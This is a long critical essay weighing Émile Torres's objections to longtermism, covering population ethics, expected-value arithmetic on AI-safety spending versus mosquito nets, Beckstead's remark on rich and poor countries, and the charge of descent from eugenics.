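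Torres also quotes Bostrom's statement, in a 2003 paper on space settlement, that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. Torres leaves out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was describing what follows from a theory he does not hold. But Torres can point to Bostrom's advice not to "fritter" resources away on "feel-good projects". Even Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, called that phrase harsh when applied to helping the global poor.

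In their September 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years", and that short-run effects act as "little more than tie-breakers". Neither line appears in the June 2021 draft. Torres's essay, published the following month, quotes both lines alongside the new draft's figure of a million lives, without telling readers that the lines and the figure come from different drafts. The Global Priorities Institute (2021), in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, announced that the new draft had a revised definition of strong longtermism and new sections on fanaticism and on how little anyone knows about the far future.

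The revision changed the tone more than the substance. The 2021 draft is less dismissive of near-term benefits and no longer calls them tie-breakers. But it still starts the search for the best options by considering only far-future effects, the same procedure that made near-term benefits tie-breakers in the earlier version.

Some longtermists concede part of the case. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a forum post about a short book in which Torres develops these criticisms, grants that many of them "strike true" against Bostrom but argues that they do not apply to Ord and other recent writers. That is fair as a judgment of the recent writers' rhetoric but not of their arithmetic, since the figure of 10¹⁴ lives comes from Greaves and MacAskill, who are among them.

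### Whether equal weights rank people

Longtermists reply that they do not rank people. A lifeboat crew that steers towards ten people in the water instead of one is ranking two rescues, and does not think the one person matters less. Likewise, each of the million people behind Torres's first button counts as much as each future person, and if the million lose, it is only because the future people outnumber them.

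The reply is correct about the total view, which gives every life the same intrinsic value. (Lives can still differ in instrumental value, which is why Beckstead's remark about rich and poor countries needs separate treatment.) But all eleven people in the water exist. On a person-affecting view, there is nobody for the second button to help, and it is a mistake to count possible people as people who can be treated equally or unequally. The disagreement is about population ethics, and it is misleading to call it "ranking some lives above others". The practical complaint is still reasonable, because a rule that favours nobody in principle will favour future people whenever there are enough of them.

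One can also resist the sum by refusing to add up tiny benefits to different people. Suppose a doctor can either save one patient's life or cure a million headaches. Many people would save the life, however many headaches the doctor could cure, because no single person with a headache has a complaint that compares with death. In the button case, each of the million living people has a claim to be saved from death, while the second button improves each possible person's chance of existing by only one in 100 million. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of views that reject this kind of adding, although Greaves and MacAskill had presented it as compatible with most plausible moral theories.

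Greaves and MacAskill answer that refusing to add up small effects across many people would have implausible implications. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to any other individual, and so does someone deciding whether to vote or to cut their carbon emissions. Yet some of these people surely ought to act, apparently because the total stakes are so high. In a footnote, however, Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identifiable people. Torres's first button does involve this, so the answer does not apply to it.

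Longtermists cannot avoid strong longtermism simply by retreating to the weaker claim that the long-term future is *a* key priority. As a statement of attitude, that claim does not require anyone to let a million people die. But MacAskill rests it partly on how many future people there could be, and once somebody puts numbers to that premise, the same calculation applies. Longtermists need a principle that blocks the calculation, and a modest preference for the living is not enough. Even if each living person counted for a hundred times as much as a future one, on the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, $100 spent on AI safety would still be worth one present life, forty times as much as the same $100 achieves when spent on mosquito nets.

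A more promising way to weaken longtermism is to limit where it applies. Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard arguments establish only the minimal version, and they do not decide whether the more expansive version is true. David Thorstad, a philosopher who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Barrett, goes further in a paper summarised by the Global Priorities Institute. He argues that options whose long-run benefits outweigh everything else are rare, so longtermism may fail in many areas of decision-making, and may fail again once we account for people's ignorance of their options. If he is right, most choices would not set the interests of living people against those of future people. This limit does not help with Torres's buttons, because that case stipulates an option with overwhelming long-run benefits.

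### Vast stakes and the fear of atrocity

Torres believes the danger goes beyond neglect, and claims in the Current Affairs essay that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Torres also says that in Bostrom's example the right thing would be to "sacrifice" billions of living people. But Bostrom's calculation compares helping one group with helping another, whereas to "sacrifice" people usually means to harm them. A donor who funds AI safety instead of mosquito nets does not kill the children who would have slept under the nets.

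Häggström has described how the same calculation could justify killing. In his hypothetical example, the head of the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified madman somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument and did the calculation might conclude that he should destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons.

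Even the cautious estimate gives this result. The attack would save 100 million lives in expectation (one in a million multiplied by 10¹⁴) and kill Germany's roughly 84 million inhabitants. If the president counts only people now alive, the expected number saved falls to 8,000. Häggström meant the case as a warning and has objected to critics' use of it against longtermism as a whole.

One of the longtermists' answers is that the president has miscalculated, because a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war and would probably raise the risk of extinction by far more than one in a million. That is very likely true, but it makes the lives of 84 million people depend on a forecast, and many defenders of atrocities have also relied on forecasts.

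Another answer is that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results. Philosophers call such prohibitions side constraints, and Greaves and MacAskill include them in their argument about what people ought to do. They claim that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious side constraint forbids it. They claim that choices about donations and careers meet these conditions. In a footnote, they ask whether strong longtermism could justify the guillotine if the French Revolution eventually made the world more liberal. They think it could not, because constraints against such serious acts are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to secure a similar long-term benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

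The difficulty is the word "nearly". Many philosophers think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but that it might be permissible to kill one to save a million. If the threshold is a number of expected lives, even a very small chance of saving 10¹⁴ future people will pass it, as in Häggström's example. Greaves and MacAskill seem to see this, since they add that it takes more than expected goodness to justify breaking such a constraint, but they do not say what else is needed. A longtermist who wants a reliable barrier has to make the prohibition absolute, or let only near-certain benefits to people count against it. Either way, expected value calculations would no longer settle whether the gravest acts are permissible.

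MacAskill has himself challenged side constraints. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that everyday acts have enormous long-run effects. A drive to the shops delays other drivers, which slightly changes when people conceive children and therefore who is born. Over the centuries, some of those people will kill and others will save lives. If causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the deaths weigh more heavily than the rescues, and the drive is wrong. The ordinary constraint then implies that we should try to do as little as possible with our lives. The response they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit the long-term future. A defender of constraints can avoid this conclusion by limiting them to harm that a person intends or can foresee, which would still rule out the guillotine and the attack on Germany,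 but longtermists cannot simply assume that the constraints hold.

Even a perfect side constraint would not resolve Torres's button example. Side constraints limit what a person may do *to* others but rarely determine whom she should help, and pressing the second button violates none of them. Appealing to them is therefore a much better reply to the charge that longtermism licenses massacre than to the charge that it abandons the living. The reply also does little to address measures short of killing, such as the mass surveillance that some writers on existential risk have considered.

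Some defenders add that Torres treats philosophical thought experiments as if they were advice to governments. They point to longtermists who are not utilitarians, such as Bostrom, to articles arguing against acting on tiny probabilities, and to organisations that tell their supporters not to do harm for a good cause. These safeguards are real, but they depend on the character of the people involved. The claim that the arithmetic was never meant for use is harder to accept, because Greaves and MacAskill call strong longtermism a matter of "the utmost importance" and say that much of what the world prioritises would change if society adopted it. Torres, however, infers the genocidal danger from the structure of the argument and cites no massacre committed in its name.

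### Counting only people who are alive today

Defenders of work on extinction risk could avoid the problems of summing over future people by counting only people now alive, since extinction would kill all eight billion or so of them. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, two researchers sympathetic to longtermism, have argued that this is enough to justify governments spending much more on reducing the risk than they do now. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would also support extreme sacrifices by the present generation that no democracy would accept.

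Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Across the eight billion people alive today, that is an expected 80,000 lives saved, at $12,500 each. Mosquito nets, at $4,000 a life, would save 250,000 people for the same money, so they do about three times as much good if future people aren't counted.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of risk, which Greaves and MacAskill deliberately set low. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1 percent, and $1 billion still reduces that chance by a hundredth, then the money saves an expected 800,000 present lives at $1,250 each. If the chance is 10 percent, the cost falls to $125. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of AI safety spending, because many people alive now will die of other causes before the century ends, and because some of the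 catastrophes would leave survivors. Still, a person who takes the surveyed experts seriously could put AI safety ahead of mosquito nets without giving any weight to future people.

Governments usually apply an easier test than whether the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. On the low estimate of risk, $1 billion would save an expected 3,400 or so of the 340 million people in the United States, a benefit of about $34 billion. The programme would be worth its cost even if it achieved only a thirtieth of what Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

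This defence avoids most of Torres's charge. It does not trade the interests of the living against those of the unborn, and it does not mention posthumans or the colonisation of space. But it is a different doctrine from longtermism. If only present people count, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everybody, a judgement Parfit rejected. A policy based on this view would put more effort into disasters that people could survive than longtermism would, and its value could not exceed eight billion lives. The defence therefore supports many of the same projects as longtermism, but not the claim that they should come before almost everything else.

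### How long the future is likely to last

Longtermists often say both that the risk of catastrophe is high and that the future is astronomically valuable, but Thorstad argues that the first claim undermines the second. *Existential Risk*, Bostrom's 2013 paper, reports that people who have studied the matter typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 percent, though it stresses how subjective these estimates are. If the risk were 20 percent in every century, humanity would have a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries and about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten, and would complete four more centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, that makes 40 billion people, 2,500 times fewer than the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴.

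In the simplest model, the expected number of centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the risk in each century. Suppose that someone could eliminate all the risk in the present century but none of it later. Humanity would be sure to complete this century and could then expect as many more as the formula gives. If the risk were 20 percent, the expected number would rise from four to five, and if it were 10 percent, from nine to ten. The gain is one century however high the risk, which is a great deal of human life but not an astronomical amount.

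The cautious estimate of 10,000 more centuries implies an average risk of about one in 10,000 per century. Anyone who accepts it and also puts the present risk at 10 or 20 percent must believe that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that a very safe one will follow. Longtermists have offered reasons to expect this. People on several planets would be harder to wipe out, and Bostrom, according to the Current Affairs essay, has argued that a friendly superintelligence would remove or reduce most other dangers. Thorstad finds such reasons too weak to support so large a fall in risk. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that new technology has so far brought new ways for humanity to destroy itself.

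Longtermists can answer that they need only a small chance of lasting safety. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will soon fall to one in a million per century, that possibility alone contributes about 10¹⁴ expected lives. Relying on a 1 percent chance is not fanatical, and Thorstad would have to show that the figure is far too high. But the estimate depends on the risk of extinction 5,000 centuries from now, about which nobody has evidence.

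Without that chance, the comparison between future and present people becomes close. If the risk is a constant 20 percent per century, and $1 billion still cuts the present risk by a guessed one in 100,000, the expected gain is about 400,000 future lives and 80,000 present ones, compared with 250,000 from mosquito nets. Reducing the risk still saves more lives by a factor of about two, but a slightly less hopeful guess about what the $1 billion can achieve would reverse the result.

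## Lives in rich and poor countries

A view can value every life equally in itself (intrinsic value) and still rank rescues by what the rescued people go on to do for others (instrumental value). Beckstead ranked rescues this way on page 11 of his 2013 dissertation, where he wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country", other things being equal. Critics of longtermism have quoted the passage ever since, often as proof that the view is racist.

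### How Beckstead reached the claim

Earlier in the same chapter, Beckstead imagines curing a child of blindness. The child has a better life, and his parents also gain free time, his school spends less on him, and he grows up to be a more productive worker. The people he helps then help others. Beckstead calls these indirect consequences ripple effects and suggests that they may outweigh the benefit to the child himself if they last long enough. Many economies have grown exponentially for two centuries, so a small early gain may compound.

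If that is right, someone choosing between good causes should favor those with large ripple effects compared with their immediate benefits. This changed Beckstead's mind in two cases. He came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important relative to other causes, because he believed it does very little to shape the far future. He also came to think that saving a life in a richer country may have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poorer country, because richer countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. He granted that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two lives matter about equally.

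Beckstead repeats the example on page 72 of his 198-page thesis, as a case where his conclusions might revise common sense. Some defenders therefore understate the passage a little when they describe it as a stray paragraph. But Beckstead never uses the example to advise people where to give.

The weakest step is the claim that innovation leads to a better far future. Beckstead himself concludes in his third chapter that changing the direction of history matters more than speeding it up, and a productive workforce mostly speeds it up. Faster development could still matter a great deal if it affected the risk of extinction, and he offers a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1 percent chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that such a war kills everyone. Getting through this period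 in 99 years instead of 100 might cut the chance of war from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. The risk of extinction would then fall by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years of civilisation if ten billion years are at stake.

But Beckstead immediately adds that he is open to someone else's calculation showing a loss of 100 years. Rich countries built the first nuclear weapons and lead the development of advanced AI. If faster innovation raises the risk of extinction, then by longtermist standards saving an engineer in California could be worse for the future than saving a farmer in Malawi. In *A harmful idea*, a reply to a defender of longtermism, Torres holds the global North almost entirely responsible for the rise in extinction risk. Torres also says there that ranking rich lives over poor ones "follows directly" from Beckstead's argument. The ranking follows only if innovation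 is good for the far future on balance, which Beckstead leaves open.

In a note later added to the passage and quoted in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Beckstead denied thinking that "lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable" and said that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary rightly objects that he has not disavowed the reasoning behind the passage. He rejects one reading of the claim and one policy that people might draw from it, but he does not withdraw the inference from productivity to importance. In a 2019 chapter, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, he still argued that the best ways of doing good get most of their expected value from long-run effects.

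### The charge of white supremacy

In a Current Affairs essay, Torres quotes the passage at length and summarises it as the claim that we should "care more about people in rich countries than poor countries". Torres responds that many poor countries are poor because of Western colonialism and exploitation. Later in the essay, Torres raises the charge that longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy", and has since confirmed holding this view.

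Gibbons, an urban researcher at the University of Salford, quotes a 1989 definition of white supremacy by the American legal scholar Ansley. Ansley uses the term for a political, economic and cultural system in which "whites overwhelmingly control power and material resources", and not only for the conscious racism of hate groups. The philosopher Mills uses it similarly in *Revisionist Ontologies*. For him it covers white privilege that has no basis in law, and it refers to the European domination of the planet that produced today's unequal distribution of power. A person can help to maintain such a system without holding racist beliefs.

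Torres argues that a policy of saving lives in rich countries first would strengthen the system Ansley describes, because it would send more help to places that already have most of the world's wealth and whose inhabitants are mostly white. Torres also reports showing the passage to scholars who study white supremacy, including some at Princeton, and finding them all appalled. Torres does not name them or give their reasons, so their reaction adds little to the argument.

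Commenters on *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* raised two objections. One was that Singapore, Qatar and Taiwan are rich and do not have white majorities. This is true, but a few exceptions would not stop the policy from favouring white people overall. The more serious objection was that most people take "white supremacist" to mean someone who thinks white people are superior and should dominate others. The Current Affairs essay names Ansley at that point but does not give her definition, so many readers will have understood a much worse accusation than the one Torres can defend. An Irish researcher, whose country's history was shaped by colonial rule, wrote that the language upset him so much that he could no longer discuss the question.

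Torres also claims that other longtermists have explicitly endorsed Beckstead's view, and cites an interview with Greaves. In it, she said that moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor has a clear place in doing good, but that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still". She did not say that this alternative was saving lives in rich countries, and it could just as well be preventing a pandemic.

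Crary relies on the passage less than Torres does. She finds a racist strain in longtermism mainly because of how it treats climate change. Longtermists rank climate change below other dangers because it probably won't kill everyone, although its harms fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous peoples. She says that individual longtermists deepen this strain, and gives Beckstead as an example. She reports him as arguing that the inhabitants of rich countries are generally more "innovative", but he wrote that the countries have more innovation. A claim about the inhabitants' qualities would be much closer to racism in the ordinary sense. Beckstead does call workers in rich countries more productive, but that need not be because they are more able. The same person usually produces far more after moving from a poor country to a rich one, because of the machines, roads and employers there.

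### Is instrumental value a good enough defence?

Avital Balwit, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, answered Torres by distinguishing intrinsic from instrumental value. In her reply, which *A harmful idea* reproduces, she says that Beckstead regards the two lives as having equal intrinsic value and thinks only that someone in a wealthy country may be better placed to prevent a catastrophe or invent something that helps future generations.

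People accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, many countries gave them to health workers first. They were more likely to catch the disease, but they were also needed to keep other people alive. Few people took the policy to mean that a nurse's life was worth more than a bus driver's.

The comparison with vaccinating nurses before bus drivers shows that Beckstead's ranking doesn't depend on thinking that poor people matter less, but it doesn't show that the ranking is fair. A bus driver who waits for a vaccine may benefit from the delay, because he may soon need the nurse's care. A farmer in Malawi who dies because a donor preferred to save an office worker in Sweden gets nothing in return, since most of the supposed benefits go to people who are not yet born. A nurse's usefulness is also easy to establish, while Beckstead uses a whole country's wealth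 to estimate how useful its inhabitants will be. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle also ranked people by their usefulness when it considered patients' income, occupation and future potential in deciding who would receive dialysis. The committee became a standard example of how not to ration medical care.

Torres replies that the charge was never about intrinsic value. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "care more about", which Torres repeats in the reply and which most readers would take to describe how much people matter. Torres's better argument is that a theory is wrong if it favours people in rich countries even "in theory", just as a theory that justified killing babies would be wrong even if there were always some practical reason not to kill them.

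This would rule out too much. Almost any view that considers consequences will sometimes favour one of two equal people, such as the only doctor on a ship, because of what that person does for others. But longtermism gives such effects far more weight than other views do. Ordinarily the life of the person in danger is the main consideration, and the good he may do later a minor one. If effects over millions of years count for nearly everything, his own life hardly affects the comparison, and his expected usefulness decides it.

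### Wealth and past injustice

The colonialism argument has a stronger version than the one Torres gives. Suppose a carpenter steals his neighbour's tools, and both men later fall ill. A donor who can save only one of them chooses the thief, because a carpenter with tools is more useful to the village. The donor has not robbed anyone and may despise the theft, but his rule rewards the thief and harms the victim a second time. If conquest and forced labour helped to make some countries rich and others poor, a rule that saves the more productive first does the same thing on a larger scale. The rule also reinforces itself, because the country that receives more help becomes healthier and more productive, which strengthens its claim to help the next time.

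Economic historians disagree about how much of today's inequality colonialism explains, but the objection requires only that colonialism explain some of it. The objection also does not depend on anyone's motives, so Beckstead's good intentions do not refute it.

He could answer that the dissertation discusses only how good the consequences would be and leaves questions of justice open. Saving the person in the rich country could then have better consequences and still be wrong. A longtermist who takes that position has to treat justice as a limit on what calculations may decide, because if justice were just another quantity in the sum, the value of the far future would easily outweigh it.

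### What the difference in cost does to the argument

Beckstead's "other things being equal" excludes the fact that matters most to a donor, which is that saving lives costs much less in poor countries. If, for illustration, saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, then $1 million saves 200 people in the poor country or one in the rich country. Saving a person in the rich country would need to have ripple effects more than 200 times as large as saving a person in the poor country to justify giving there instead.

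The ripple effects of a rescue in the rich country would have to be more than 200 times as large as those of a rescue in the poor country, because the lives saved directly count too. Suppose each rescue in the poor country does as much good through its ripple effects as saving ten further lives. Then 200 rescues do as much good as saving 2,200 lives (200 × 11). To match them, the single rescue in the rich country would need ripple effects as good as saving 2,199 lives, about 220 times those of each rescue in the poor country. At $10 million per life in the rich country, the figure that American agencies use, the ripple effects would have to be more than 2,000 times as large.

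Nobody has measured the real ratio. Average income in the United States is roughly 40 to 50 times that in Malawi after adjusting for prices. If ripple effects rose in proportion to income, giving in Malawi would still do at least four times as much good in this example. The gap in inventions is much wider, and someone who thought only inventions mattered might get a ratio above 200. But few of the patients an extra $1 million would save in a rich country are inventors, and many are old, whereas mosquito nets mainly save young children.

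The lower cost of saving lives in poor countries therefore gives donors a reason to send money there despite Beckstead's argument. That reason is much weaker when the cost is about the same everywhere. In a pandemic, a dose of vaccine costs about the same to make whoever receives it. Someone dividing a fixed number of doses between countries would be close to the situation Beckstead describes, and his reasoning would favour sending them to rich countries first. His later note about public health suggests the opposite, but it does not explain what is wrong with the reasoning in such a case.

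### What longtermists have done

No effective altruist organisation appears to have moved money from patients in poor countries to patients in rich ones because of the passage in the dissertation. However, at least one effective altruist has since argued that saving lives in rich countries may be better if economic growth is the best guide to future welfare.

Beckstead himself gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a graduate student, according to Balwit. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, reports that he had been director of research at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and a summer analyst at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Balwit also says that members of Giving What We Can had donated more than $240 million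 by the time of her reply, mostly to charities working in lower-income countries.

Effective altruists still direct their global health spending to poor countries, because a donation saves the most lives there. For years, GiveWell's main recommendations have been mosquito nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and small payments to Nigerian parents who have their babies vaccinated.

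Torres says the criticism is of an idea, not of how particular people behave, and credits Beckstead for his donations. The distinction is fair, but the charge that longtermism supports white supremacy in Ansley's sense is about who ends up with resources. To support that charge, Torres would need evidence that the ranking changed where money went, and the evidence from global health shows that it did not.

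Torres also worries that people in poor countries will lose out as effective altruists turn to the far future, and there is better evidence for this. Beckstead's career moved in that direction, first to overseeing grants for reducing catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and then to running FTX's Future Fund until the company collapsed in 2022. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* accepts that longtermists may in practice fund scientists and charities in rich countries, but says the intended beneficiaries are future generations, much as a grant to a European laboratory for a malaria vaccine is meant to benefit people elsewhere. However, the malaria grant targets a disease that mainly kills poor people now, while a grant for AI safety helps them only as much as it helps everyone else.

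## The charge of descent from eugenics

Eugenicists also ranked people by what they would contribute to the future. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Francis Galton named it in 1883 and hoped to "further the ends of evolution more rapidly" than nature would (quoted by the University of Fribourg). Positive eugenics encouraged supposedly gifted people to have large families, and negative eugenics tried to stop supposedly unfit people from having children. According to Torres's *A Short History of Eugenics*, published by Truthdig, California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will, and the Nazis studied its programme before sterilising more than 400,000.

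Gebru and Torres argue that longtermism continues the eugenic tradition. They claim that longtermist ideas come partly from eugenicists, that many longtermists share the eugenicists' prejudices, and that longtermists, like the eugenicists, want superior people to replace inferior ones. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Seven movements under one acronym

Gebru and Torres set out the case in "The TESCREAL bundle", which the online journal First Monday published in April 2024. They ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that they drew on writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can show where ideas came from, but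 not how many people in the AI industry believe them. Gebru and Torres accept that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these movements.

They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters could change the population only over generations, by controlling who reproduced. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter human traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as second-wave eugenics and group it with six related movements:

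- Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond present human biological limits.
- Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, added free markets and a belief in boundless growth.
- Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in history, called the Singularity.
- Modern cosmists, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want minds merged with machines to spread through space and remake the universe.
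- Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong from 2009, try to improve human reasoning.

The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism. Globaia's digest of the paper describes longtermism in nearly its strong form and presents becoming posthuman as central to it, though longtermists disagree among themselves about whether it is.

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the movements as a bundle. The movements share roots and members. Bostrom, for example, was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped to found longtermism. They also share visions of utopia and apocalypse, in which AGI will either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity. According to the paper, discriminatory attitudes and an obsession with IQ pervade all of them. Finally, they are influential, because billionaires who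 belong to them or share their vision have given them tens of billions of dollars.

Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose, and that companies use the language of "safety" to escape blame. Neither argument depends on the paper's claims about eugenics. Gebru and Torres also make a more ambitious historical claim, that descent from eugenics helps to cause prejudice in the movement to build AGI. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, they write that the thinking behind much of the AGI effort is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", and that "as a result" the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement.

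### Julian Huxley and the question of ancestry

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres's primer in Truthdig, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, describes Huxley as promoting control over "the mechanisms of heredity" and saying that the human species can "transcend itself". Torres sees a similarity between Huxley's hope that humanity would fulfil its real destiny and Ord's wish for it to fulfil its potential. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe does not mention posthumans, but elsewhere in *The Precipice* he writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy".

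The link between eugenics and transhumanism is therefore real, although Huxley's idea differed from later versions. He described transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas many of today's transhumanists hope for a new species or for minds that run on computers.

The link to longtermism is less direct. In a 2025 Tribune interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids". Torres had used the same phrase for longtermism in January 2023, but longtermism also has other sources. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars does not draw on Huxley. The primer traces effective altruism to Singer's 1972 essay on famine and to Ord and MacAskill's comparisons of charities, and says that longtermism began when effective altruists came across Bostrom's estimates of the future population. Elsewhere Torres writes that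 effective altruism emerged from Rationalism, which Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, founded. Both influences may have mattered, but only Rationalism connects donors to malaria charities with transhumanism.

Ancestry also does not explain the prejudice well. By Torres's own account, Huxley decided after watching the rise of Nazism that eugenicists should reject racism. If later transhumanists held racist views, they are unlikely to have inherited them from him. *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, is an obvious more recent influence. It came out in 1994, when the Extropians' mailing list was at its liveliest, and started a bitter public argument about race and IQ.

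Even if longtermism descends from eugenics, concluding that it is false for that reason would be the genetic fallacy. The more important question is how much eugenic thinking remains in it.

### Bostrom's email and apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were "more stupid" than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant a difference in average IQ, that he did not dislike black people and that he did not think it fair to treat them badly. He used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought most people would hear the sentence. He was arguing that blunt language, which he and others on the list enjoyed, might put off outsiders.

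Torres came across the email in 2022 and asked other people on the thread, and Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, whether it was genuine. Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, shortly before Truthdig published Torres's article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. He repudiated the email, wrote that it did not represent his views then or now, and called the use of the slur repulsive. But he left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups.

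Torres finds it hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996. The apology doesn't establish that, since Bostrom may have declined to answer the question because he has no settled view. Still, it was odd to leave the question open while apologising for having answered it so crudely.

The email is strong evidence about Bostrom at 23 and weaker evidence about him at 49. It is also some evidence about the Extropians. Another participant on the list wished for "the separation of the white and black races", and a year later the MIT Extropians sent new students a pamphlet claiming that the average woman at MIT was less intelligent than the average man there, with a similar claim about minorities. Some list members objected to the racist messages, including Bostrom's. The argument that extinction would be a terrible loss depends on population ethics, so none of this affects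 it.

### "Dysgenic" pressures and the interest in IQ

The evidence most closely tied to longtermist theory is in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic" pressures among the dangers. "Dysgenic", the opposite of "eugenic", refers to the supposed genetic decline of a population. Bostrom wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children, and that over a long time humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres points out that the same fear motivated forced sterilisation, bans on interracial marriage and restrictions on immigration.

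Torres doesn't mention that Bostrom then played the danger down. Bostrom noted that IQ scores had risen sharply over the previous century, and said that natural evolution was probably too slow to matter before other developments made the issue moot. One was genetic engineering, which might soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence. The passage is less alarming than Torres's quotation suggests, but it does treat intelligence as something to protect by genetic means. In a 2017 chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the point about fertility and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which said that nonwhite people had more children and lower test scores on average. The idea clearly stayed with Bostrom, but longtermism doesn't depend on it. Greaves and MacAskill don't use it, and Bostrom could have left it out of the 2002 paper without changing the main argument.

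Torres also traces the influence of Murray, who has argued that genes probably contribute to differences in average IQ between racial groups. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu cited *The Bell Curve* for the links between IQ and poverty, crime and dropping out of school, which is not the same as endorsing its claims about race. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many Rationalists admire, went further. In a leaked email, he called the belief in genetic differences between groups "probably partially correct" and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. Other examples are much weaker. Sam Harris, a podcaster who has defended Murray, endorsed MacAskill's book and had MacAskill and Ord on his podcast, but authors appear on popular podcasts for many reasons.

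Torres acknowledges that not all effective altruists or longtermists hold such views, but claims that influential members express, promote "or at least" tolerate them. Torres's examples support that claim, but without a survey or comparison group they do not show that the attitudes are widespread, let alone more common than among other academics or software engineers.

Cremer reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested scoring people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. Someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. People also lost points for working on global poverty or climate change. PELTIV ranked the movement's own members by instrumental value, the same kind of ranking that Beckstead applied to rich and poor countries. Many employers rank applicants by ability, and PELTIV had nothing to do with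 who should live or have children, but it does show that the emphasis on intelligence went beyond conversation.

### Does a posthuman ideal rank people?

The charge about aims would stand even if no longtermist were racist. The Longmore Institute, a disability institute in San Francisco, says that eugenics always involves judging how desirable a person is by their body. Transhumanists describe the beings they hope to create as healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than we are. If those qualities make posthumans superior, people with less of them seem to be inferior, and many disabled people would rank near the bottom.

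One reply is that a person can value a quality without looking down on those who lack it. A doctor who treats asthma thinks it is better to breathe easily, but does not think less of her patients. Similarly, vaccinating people against polio does not insult those who have had it.

Disabled critics of transhumanism can accept this and still object to how others decide what counts as an improvement. Many deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language and don't consider deafness a defect. A wheelchair user may find that stairs and employers limit her more than her legs do. Disabled people also tend to rate their lives more highly than other people expect, which is a reason to be cautious about measuring how good a life is by a list of abilities.

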